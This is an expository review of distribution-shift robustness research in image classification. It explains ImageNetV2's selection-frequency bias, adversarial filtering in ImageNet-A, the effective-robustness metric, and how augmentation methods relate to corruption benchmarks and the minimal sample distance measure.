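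Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even the matched version was not truly matched. About ten workers judged each picture, so its measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of its true one. They illustrate the effect of this noise with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that landed heads every time, those coins look just like the coins from A, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips.

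Most of the Flickr candidates had a lower true selection frequency (the share of annotators who accept an image's label) than the ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have been overestimated by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgments per image, the ImageNet images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, although the earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 two points ahead. The original data show the same bias, since rebuilding the set with five judgments per image instead of ten increased the average accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

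They then estimated how models would score if the true frequencies matched. Reweighting the pictures by the new readings reduced the average loss from 11.7 to 5.7 points, but some bias remained because 40 judgments are noisy too. A standard statistical correction brought the loss down to 4.6 points, and a model of the noise brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The last figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the frequency distributions, but all three methods reduced the loss.

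This supports the view that the new images were harder, and explains much of why. It also weakens one argument against overfitting. After the correction, a one-point gain on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNetV2, so better models no longer clearly had smaller accuracy drops. Models still improved about as much on new images as on old ones, so severe overfitting seems unlikely, but a small constant amount could account for part of the remaining 3.6-point drop. This particular bias does not affect the CIFAR-10 result, since nobody used selection frequencies to build CIFAR-10.1.

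*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022) examined which CIFAR-10.1 images cause the drop in accuracy. The researchers trained a group of networks and gave each image a confusion score, which is high when the networks' combined prediction is spread over several classes. The average score was 0.36 on the original test images and 0.55 on CIFAR-10.1, and most of the lost accuracy came from the confusing images. These included gray pictures, objects in unusual colors, and airplanes with no wings or tail visible. CIFAR-10.1 seems to contain a larger share of a kind of image that was already difficult in the original test set.

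### Human scores on ImageNetV2

A lower score on the new photographs is weak evidence about the robustness of neural networks if people also find those photographs harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by labelling photographs themselves. Five of them studied the 1,000 classes, with help from a dog-show judge on the breeds, and wrote a 400-page guide. Each then labelled the same 2,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, in mixed order. Because a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, the team recorded every valid label for each picture and counted an answer as correct if it matched any of them.

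| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

FixRes, which was also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, was 3.6 points more accurate than person A on ImageNet but 1.5 points less accurate on ImageNetV2. Lower clean accuracy therefore can't explain why the model lost more. With 1,000 photographs per test set, each score is uncertain by a point or two, so the reversal for this one pair is weak evidence. But all five people lost almost no accuracy, while all 72 models in the study lost about 5 to 8 points.

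The five people were experts by the end, and all had co-written the paper. Persons A, B and C had also reviewed the test photographs and their labels months earlier, so they might have remembered some of them. D and E had not, and their accuracy fell just as little. The study shows that experts can reach high, nearly equal accuracy on both sets, which suggests that the models' drop in accuracy is a weakness of the models. It doesn't show how ordinary people would do.

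The size of that weakness depends on the labels. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models, including much newer ones, and found accuracy losses of about 6 to 14 points under the usual scoring. When they accepted any valid label, the losses shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They conclude that the drop comes largely from scoring, because about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with 16% in ImageNet.

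That contrast may be exaggerated, since the two sets of labels came from different projects. The ImageNet labels come from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which combined five people's ratings of each proposed label and discarded 3,163 pictures left with no label. Anzaku's group relabelled ImageNetV2. If one procedure accepts extra labels more readily, its test set becomes easier. Shankar and colleagues used the same reviewers for both sets and, according to figures quoted by Anzaku and colleagues, found several valid labels on 30.0% of ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 pictures. Their loss of 5 to 8 points is probably the safer estimate for models of that period. Scoring does account for part of the original loss of 11 to 14 points.

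### Staged photographs and neighboring video frames

Rebuilding a test set introduces many small changes, and nobody can list them all. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, gives up some realism to make the changes explicit. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its collectors recruited people online to take the photographs and controlled the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. A chair might lie on its side on a bed, for example. The shift is still natural, but the collectors know which conventions of ordinary photography they did not follow.

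Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on each shifted set with clean accuracy on the same ImageNet classes. They also note that a later review found questionable labels in ObjectNet, but that a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

Video offers a way to keep almost everything constant. Two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, consist of short runs of frames that look nearly identical to a person. One frame in each run is the anchor. A model's ordinary score is its accuracy on the anchors, and its stricter score also counts the frames around them:

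pm-k accuracy = share of anchors for which the model is right on every frame from k before to k after

With k = 10, a model that labels 20 of the 21 frames correctly gets no credit for that run. This is a worst-case measure like adversarial robustness, except that the alterations come from the video itself. Unlike the flip rate on ImageNet-P, it also requires the model's answers to be correct.

The video sets contain two shifts. Going from ImageNet photographs to anchor frames changes the dataset, while going from each anchor to its worst neighboring frame tests stability. A model can handle one shift well and the other badly, so a single accuracy drop from ImageNet to the worst frame would combine the two effects. The sets are also small and cover few classes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchors in 30 broad classes, and YTBB-Robust has 2,530 in 24.

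### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. Its collectors used a model to choose pictures, which the collectors of ImageNetV2 had not done. They downloaded many pictures for each class from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then deleted every picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Choosing test examples by a model's mistakes in this way is called adversarial filtering. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. People then removed unsuitable pictures by hand.

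ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so ResNet-50's low score on it is not evidence that the model is fragile. Other models might not fail on these images. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy changes sharply around ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

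An invented example shows how filtering can produce such a bend. Out of 1,000 pictures, ResNet-50 gets 760 right, and the collectors keep the 240 it gets wrong. A weaker model gets 700 of the 1,000 right, including 5 of the 240, so it scores 2% on the filtered set. A newer model gets 780 right, including 40 of the 240, so it scores 17%. The newer model beats ResNet-50 by two points on the full collection and by more than eight times as much on the filtered set, although nothing in the example makes it especially robust. The 15% rule probably pushes weaker models even closer to chance, because it removes the pictures that ResNet-50 came nearest to getting right.

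The bend appears only if weaker models share most of ResNet-50's mistakes, and they evidently do. The pictures are therefore hard for a whole generation of models but may not be hard for the next. Taori and colleagues describe the same pattern in language processing. Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning, also used questions filtered against existing models. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

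A very low score on a filtered test set is therefore a poor guide to how long the set will stay difficult, and a fast rise afterwards can exaggerate progress. On shifted sets that were not filtered this way, models initially lost less accuracy, but later models recovered the loss more slowly. Filtering is still an easy way to find real photographs that current models get wrong. However, ResNet-50 is the wrong baseline for the resulting scores, and an eight-point gap between two newer models on ImageNet-A may reflect a difference of only one point in clean accuracy.

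## 2020: subtracting what clean accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues compared models with dozens of ordinary networks, because a comparison with AlexNet alone cannot show how much accuracy a network with a given clean accuracy normally loses under distribution shift. They fitted a line to the ordinary networks' results and called any other model's distance above or below it effective robustness.

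### How the calculation works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Test a set of standard models on both the clean and the shifted test set. For Taori and colleagues, a standard model is one that learned only from the usual ImageNet training images, without any method meant to make it robust.
2. Rescale all the accuracies with the logit function.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts rescaled shifted accuracy from rescaled clean accuracy.
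4. Find the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for the model of interest, convert it back to a percentage and subtract it from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

The logit of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, and 90% has a logit of ln 9, or 2.20. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which seems reasonable because the first rise removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. Taori and colleagues had no theoretical reason to use the logit. They chose it because it gave the straightest lines, and *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The logit also keeps every predicted accuracy between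 0% and 100%.

Let x be a model's clean accuracy and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) writes the line with a slope w and an intercept b:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of 1.15, so its predicted logit on the shifted set is 0.55, which converts back to 63.5% accuracy. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, the prediction is 83.2%. The table applies this invented line to five models. Models A and B are the pair from the start, whose effective robustness depended on other models.

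| Model | Clean | Predicted | Actual | Drop | Ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weaker | 76% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 12.5 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Ordinary, stronger | 90% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 6.8 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Specially trained | 76% | 63.5% | 68.0% | 8.0 | 0.89 | +4.5 |
| A | 80% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 5.0 | 0.94 | +6.3 |
| B | 90% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 14.0 | 0.84 | −7.2 |

The drop shrinks from 12.5 to 6.8 points between the two ordinary models, although neither is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. The drop and the ratio both rank the stronger ordinary model above the specially trained one. Effective robustness reverses that order because only the specially trained model beats its prediction. Model A would beat B with almost any realistic line, because the line only has to predict a score for a 90% model that is more than one point above the score for an 80% model.

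A model can score zero and still lose accuracy under the shift. The weaker ordinary model scores zero, yet its accuracy is 12.5 points lower on the shifted set. Effective robustness compares a model with current practice, so if every network in use failed on some shift to the same degree, they would all score zero. On ImageNetV2, every standard model loses accuracy, while Shankar and colleagues' human labellers lost less than a point.

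### Relative robustness

A method can raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Suppose that a new training method takes the 76% model down to 60% on clean images and 52% on shifted ones. The line predicts 45.2% for a 60% model, so effective robustness is +6.8 points, but the model now gets 11.5 points fewer shifted images right than before. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f and the version f′ that the method produces from it,

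relative robustness = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

Here it is −11.5 points. Relative robustness alone would not be enough either, because it rises with any gain in general accuracy. If the method had moved the model to 80% and 68.7%, relative robustness would be +5.2 points and effective robustness would be zero. Taori and colleagues require a useful method to score above zero on both.

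A ResNet-50 that they trained on defocus-blurred images scored 31.9% on clean ImageNet, less than half of what an ordinary ResNet-50 scores. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was +1.3 points, the same as that of a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which had 85.4% clean accuracy.

Even a method that meets both conditions may not be worth using. If it moved the 76% model to 72% on clean images and 65% on shifted ones, effective robustness would be +6.5 and relative robustness +1.5. But the model would lose four points on clean images, so its average accuracy would fall if more than about 27% of the images it is used on are clean. Measuring relative robustness also requires a matching model without the method, which does not always exist.

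*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applied both conditions to models trained on few labelled examples and found that methods often failed to meet both at once.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which included seven natural shifts, many corruptions at five severities, restyled images and adversarial attacks. The main text lists 78 standard models, 86 that used some method meant to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data, for a total of 194. The appendix lists 88 standard models, which accounts for the other ten.

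The standard models lay close to a line on most of the four sets of newly collected images. The r² in the table is the share of variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shifted test set | r² |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues attribute the weaker fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that do not match ImageNet's well, and perhaps to the small size of the video sets. On ImageNetV2, the fit is nearly perfect for designs from AlexNet to the much later and more accurate EfficientNet family. Better designs raised accuracy on the new photographs by about as much as their clean accuracy predicted.

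Most methods meant to improve robustness did not move models far from the line either. The main exceptions at high accuracy were some models trained on more data:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, four sizes | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.3 to +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million Google images | +1.1 |
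| ResNet-101 | the same Google images | −0.2 |
| BiT-M, five sizes | the full ImageNet, about 21,800 classes | −1.4 to −0.3 |

These gains are small. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points for NoisyStudent, and the model lost 7.5, so the extra data removed about an eighth of the expected loss. The gains are also not much larger than the scatter among standard models, which runs from about −0.9 to +1.0. Four ResNet-50s with ordinary training range from −0.8 to +0.3. A single model at +1.1 is therefore weak evidence. The Instagram result is more convincing because all four networks lie above that range.

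More images of the same kind did not improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets containing between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, or on fewer of its classes, accuracy changed but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter more than the number of images, or that the number matters only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

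Adversarially trained models, which learn from images that an attacker has altered, show why both measures are necessary. On the stricter video score, which requires a right answer on every frame near the anchor, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. For versions of ResNet-50, a comparison with the ordinary network is possible:

| Adversarially trained ResNet-50s | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
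|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +4.3 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +3.9 | −0.7 |

These networks lose less accuracy between the anchor and the worst nearby frame than their anchor accuracy predicts. But their anchor accuracy is much lower, so on average the ordinary ResNet-50 still labels more whole runs correctly. Among the models trained on more data, only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with a clear gain, of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

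A few simple methods did meet both conditions on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. For example, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images gave it 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness. The same network scored −0.2 on ImageNetV2, so the benefit did not extend to the new photographs in that dataset.

### Does corruption robustness carry over to natural shifts?

If robustness to ImageNet-C's corruptions carried over to natural shifts, researchers could avoid much of the expense of collecting new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this on the models outside the standard group by comparing each model's effective robustness to corruptions with its effective robustness to ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none, so one score accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. When they used adversarial attacks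 instead of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

The result depends on the natural shift. Robustness to corruptions had almost no correlation with robustness on ObjectNet, but correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 with robustness on the anchor frames of the two video sets. Some single corruptions correlated more strongly than the average over all corruptions. For example, robustness to one version of the brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, yet a network trained on brightened images had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

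The choice of measure matters a great deal. Taori and colleagues report that an earlier study by Gu and others found correlations near 0.95 between stability on video and accuracy under color corruptions. After accounting for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5. Cleaner video data may explain part of the difference, but one of their networks, trained on images with altered color saturation, supports the lower figures. It lost 1 point under that corruption, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but it lost 18 points on video, compared with 19.

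Most models lie within about a point and a half of the line on ImageNetV2, so chance probably accounts for a large share of the differences between them and makes the correlation of 0.24 lower than it would otherwise be. The result is good evidence that corruption training did not produce large gains on ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence about small gains.

#### The Many Faces of Robustness

The main challenge came from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020), which responded to an earlier draft by Taori and colleagues. Basart and colleagues built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures. ImageNet's collectors had told annotators to exclude drawings and paintings, so the style is new to a network trained only on ImageNet. Basart and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally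 blurred photographs, the Real Blurry Images, by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry".

They tested several kinds of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. Style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks, and AugMix combines simple operations at random. DeepAugment, their own method, passes each photograph through an image-processing network whose internals they have randomly distorted. The table gives error rates, with clean error measured on ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

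| ResNet-50 version | Clean error | ImageNet-R error | Real blur error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| Pre-trained on a larger ImageNet | 7.0% | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

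Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left clean error almost unchanged, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues later tested this network and measured an effective robustness of +10.2 points. This is a counterexample to the claim that synthetic alterations never help with natural shifts. The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap between clean and shifted error, 43.5 points against 56.0 for the ordinary network, but it has the highest error on every test in the table.

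The blurred photographs also support the idea of transfer, since models ranked in a similar order on real blur and on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs. But DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the average error by 20 points on simulated blur, from 65% to 45%, and by only 7 points on real blur.

Two further datasets gave the opposite result. Basart and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of business from storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on storefronts in France. The ordinary network's error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix, the best augmentation, barely helped, with error rising from 26.6% to 55.4%. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item was hidden, methods improved scores on shifted data only about as much as on familiar data.

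#### How the two results fit together

In the published version of *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, a stronger claim than their own storefront results support. Taori and colleagues replied that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. They also found that robustness to corruptions and robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 across all the nonstandard models, but 0.76 among those that used neither adversarial training nor extra data.

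Little of the factual dispute remains after this exchange. Basart and colleagues proposed that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines how it handles every shift. Augmentations such as DeepAugment mainly disturb texture and fine detail, so they help when the new images differ in those respects, as paintings and blurred photographs do, but help little with differences in the design of French shops or in which photographs the collectors chose. This explanation fits the results, but Basart and colleagues arrived at it after seeing them. A stronger test would be to predict which methods will help on a new shift before measuring their effect.

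ImageNet-R also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a shift. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, far more than any augmentation did. But Instagram contains many drawings and other artworks, so the network may already have been trained on images like those in ImageNet-R.

Researchers later looked for corruptions that better predict robustness to natural shifts. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups according to how much training on one corruption improved robustness to another. They built benchmarks with three corruptions from each group. Scores on these benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.75 with robustness on five natural test sets, compared with 0.70 or less for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Covering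 more groups and balancing them both raised the correlation.

On ImageNetV2, however, both older benchmarks reached correlations of at least 0.86, which seems to contradict the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues. This is probably because Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by the plain drop in accuracy. They state that this measure requires models of comparable clean accuracy and that theirs met the condition. But their models range from ResNet-18 to an Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101, which score 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' list. More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy on both corruptions and new photographs, so clean accuracy probably explains some of the high correlation.

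*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) has the same limitation. It finds that, for models that label the parts of street scenes, scores on simulated corruptions correlate very strongly with scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The comparison uses raw scores, so it can't show that a method that improves robustness to simulated fog will do the same for real fog.

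### How much depends on the line

Effective robustness is a distance from a line, so it changes when researchers fit the line differently. The fit depends partly on which models they count as standard. Taori and colleagues include EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mix of image alterations, but not networks trained with AugMix, which they treat as a robustness method. If AugMix became routine and moved into the standard group, the line would shift toward those networks and their scores would shrink, even though the networks had not changed.

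Other papers choose different baseline models. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* uses models trained from scratch and changes the set from one experiment to the next. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* fits one line to 36 models trained on ImageNet and another to 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of web photographs. A YFCC model close to the YFCC line can therefore have a score well away from zero when measured against the ImageNet line. This later led researchers to question the choice of in-distribution test set for web-trained models.

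The scale matters too, above all for models that are more accurate than any in the baseline. Suppose that a baseline has only two models, one with 60% clean and 45.2% shifted accuracy and the other with 76% and 63.5%. Three ways of drawing a line through them give different predictions for a model with 90% clean accuracy:

| Scale | Predicted shifted accuracy at 90% clean |
|---|---|
| Plain percentages | 79.5% |
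| Probit | 82.6% |
| Logit | 83.2% |

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* replaces the logit with the probit, a similar rescaling based on the bell curve. A model that actually scores 83.2% has an effective robustness of zero on the logit scale, +0.6 on the probit scale and +3.7 in plain percentages. Even a difference of 0.6 is not negligible when the gains on ImageNetV2 are one or two points. NoisyStudent's clean accuracy is 88.3%, while no standard model in the study exceeds 84.7%, so its expected score also comes from extending the line beyond the data.

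The score means little when the standard models do not lie near a line, because a model may then be far from the line for the same unknown reasons as the others. The large gains on YTBB-Robust are therefore less certain than their size suggests. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. They warned that other shifts might follow a different trend or depend on more than clean accuracy. From 2021, research on "accuracy on the line" examined when the linear pattern holds.

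### A second meaning of "effective robustness"

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses "effective robustness" for the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy and notes that this differs from the earlier definition. The ratio can be calculated without baseline models, but in the invented example it rose with clean accuracy while effective robustness in the original sense stayed at zero.

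In Ponnock's own results, the two measures led to opposite conclusions. He trained small image classifiers for different lengths of time to copy the attention maps of an existing network, which record the parts of an image that the network combines at each step. Across 15 of these classifiers, the correlation between training length and the ratio was +0.978, so longer training appeared to make them more robust. When he used distances from a fitted line instead, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline models. The classifiers that trained longer had gained accuracy on shifted images, but less than their higher clean accuracy predicted.

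The negative figures are also uncertain, because Ponnock had only 24 models for the baseline, with clean accuracies between about 82% and 89%, which he considers too few for a reliable line. He bases his main conclusions on comparisons between models of equal or nearly equal clean accuracy, which rank the same under both definitions.

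## 2019 to 2023: methods that fit the corruption benchmark

Like higher clean accuracy, training on images that resemble the test corruptions can raise a model's shifted score without making it more robust in general. From 2019, several data augmentation methods greatly reduced error on ImageNet-C, and most of them followed the rule against training on the exact test corruptions.

### Four augmentation methods

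*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) alters training photographs with simple operations such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of colors). For each photograph, it applies three separate chains of one to three random operations, blends the three results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. Blending adds variety while keeping the picture recognizable, whereas a long chain of operations may make it unrecognizable. The method makes two such versions of each photograph, and training penalizes the network if its predictions for them and for the original differ. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone cut a network's average error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2%.

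AugMix excluded contrast, color, brightness and sharpness operations from its augmentations, and used no noise or blur, to keep the test corruptions out of training. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 80.6 to 68.4, while its clean error fell by only 1.5 points.

Patch Gaussian does not follow the rule as strictly, because its noise is one of the 15 test types. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the patch size and noise strength by measuring accuracy under Gaussian noise alone, subject to a minimum clean accuracy. They argued that this kept their choices from overfitting to the benchmark, but it is weak protection given the overlap. Their scores without the three noise types are more informative. On the images without extra JPEG compression, excluding those types shrinks the method's reduction in corruption error from 13% to 3% for a ResNet-50 and from 16% to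 7% for the larger ResNet-200.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), first trained on Gaussian noise over the whole image and found that its strength mattered a great deal. They then developed adversarial noise training, in which a small second network generates the noise. Training alternates between the generator, which learns what noise of a fixed overall size most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier, which learns to classify images with that noise. Half of the training images stay clean, and some receive noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier can still handle it. One version of the method uses independent noise in each pixel, and another uses noise correlated across blocks of three by three pixels, which helped with simulated snow.

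DeepAugment makes training images by passing pictures through two distorted networks, one built to compress images and one to enlarge them. Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose the distortions carefully, and they found that even untrained networks with random weights produced useful training images. They say DeepAugment's alterations do not overlap with those in ImageNet-C.

The table compares the methods on a ResNet-50. The Patch Gaussian score comes from the method's own paper. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) reported the other scores, after testing networks that the methods' developers had released.

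| Training | Change to the training images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | cropping and mirroring | 76.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in a random square | 71.4 |
| AugMix | blends of simple operations | 65.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | noise that raises the classifier's error | 63.4 |
| DeepAugment | distorted image-processing networks | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | both | 53.6 |

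### Was noise training overfitting?

Rusak and colleagues argued that their result did not come from overfitting to the benchmark's three noise types, because accuracy also rose on its other 12 corruption types. They published average accuracy over all 15 types and over those 12, so readers can calculate the average for the three noise types.

| Training | All 15 types | 12 types without noise | 3 noise types (calculated) |
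|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% | 27% |
| Speckle noise | 46.4% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gaussian noise, best single strength | 49.4% | 47.1% | 59% |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% | 65% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated pixels | 50.4% | 47.0% | 64% |
| AugMix | 48.3% | 50.4% | 40% |

The argument is partly right. Adversarial noise training with independent pixels raised accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 5.4 points, so the network learned something that helps beyond noise. But accuracy on noise rose by about 38 points, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall gain. Adversarial noise training also beats AugMix on the full benchmark but loses to it when the noise types are excluded.

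Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets whenever a model had trained on a test corruption. They also bracketed the scores of the independent-pixel version of their own method, because its generator sometimes produces noise close to the benchmark's. They pointed out that AugMix's posterize operation looks much like JPEG compression, so it is hard to draw a clear line between training and test alterations.

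Leaving out the noise types removes only the overlap that a researcher thinks to look for. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that overlap can be less obvious. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one kind of operation each, overlaying several altered copies of a picture as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. No network had trained on blur, but those trained on geometric operations did much better than a network with ordinary training, while color operations gave no benefit. The likely reason is that overlaid copies of a picture, each slightly shifted, look like blur.

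### Minimal sample distance

To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues represented every image alteration as a point in a feature space. They took a network trained with only the usual cropping and mirroring and read off the numbers in its last hidden layer, the one just before its output. Let g(x) be these numbers for image x. The position of an alteration t is the average change that it causes:

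f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Two alterations are close together if they change the network's internal picture of an image in similar ways, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common. The minimal sample distance (MSD) between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest of many randomly drawn augmentations:

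MSD = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

Here c stands for random instances of the corruption, and the double bars mean straight-line distance.

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions and a corruption's average position is (4, 3). Scheme P produces augmentations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 2), which are 5, 4.2 and 1 away from the corruption, so its MSD is 1. Scheme Q produces augmentations at (2, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4), the nearest of which is 2 away, so its MSD is 2. P is closer to the corruption by MSD, even though the average position of its augmentations is 3.3 away and Q's is 2 away.

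Mintun and colleagues based their measure on the nearest augmentation because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A measure based on average positions would have predicted a steady rise in error as the share of noisy images fell.

#### 512 augmentation schemes

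Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10-C with nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change color. They treated each subset of the nine as a scheme, for a total of 2⁹ = 512. They trained a network with each scheme and calculated the scheme's MSD from 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the schemes come in the same order by distance as by error. The highest value was 0.90, for impulse noise. The three types below 0.6 were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). When they used a different network to define the feature space, most correlations fell slightly, but the same three types remained the weakest.

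These correlations alone do not prove that similarity lowers error. A scheme with more operations tends to come closer to every corruption, but it also gives the network more varied training images, and that variety could be what lowers the error. A second experiment by Mintun and colleagues gives better evidence. They drew 100,000 AugMix alterations, sorted them by distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small selections. Training on about 100 of the closest alterations was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, by roughly one point at best, while training on the farthest ones did about five points worse. The farthest alterations may also be less varied, but both groups came from the same method, so the number of operations affects this comparison much less.

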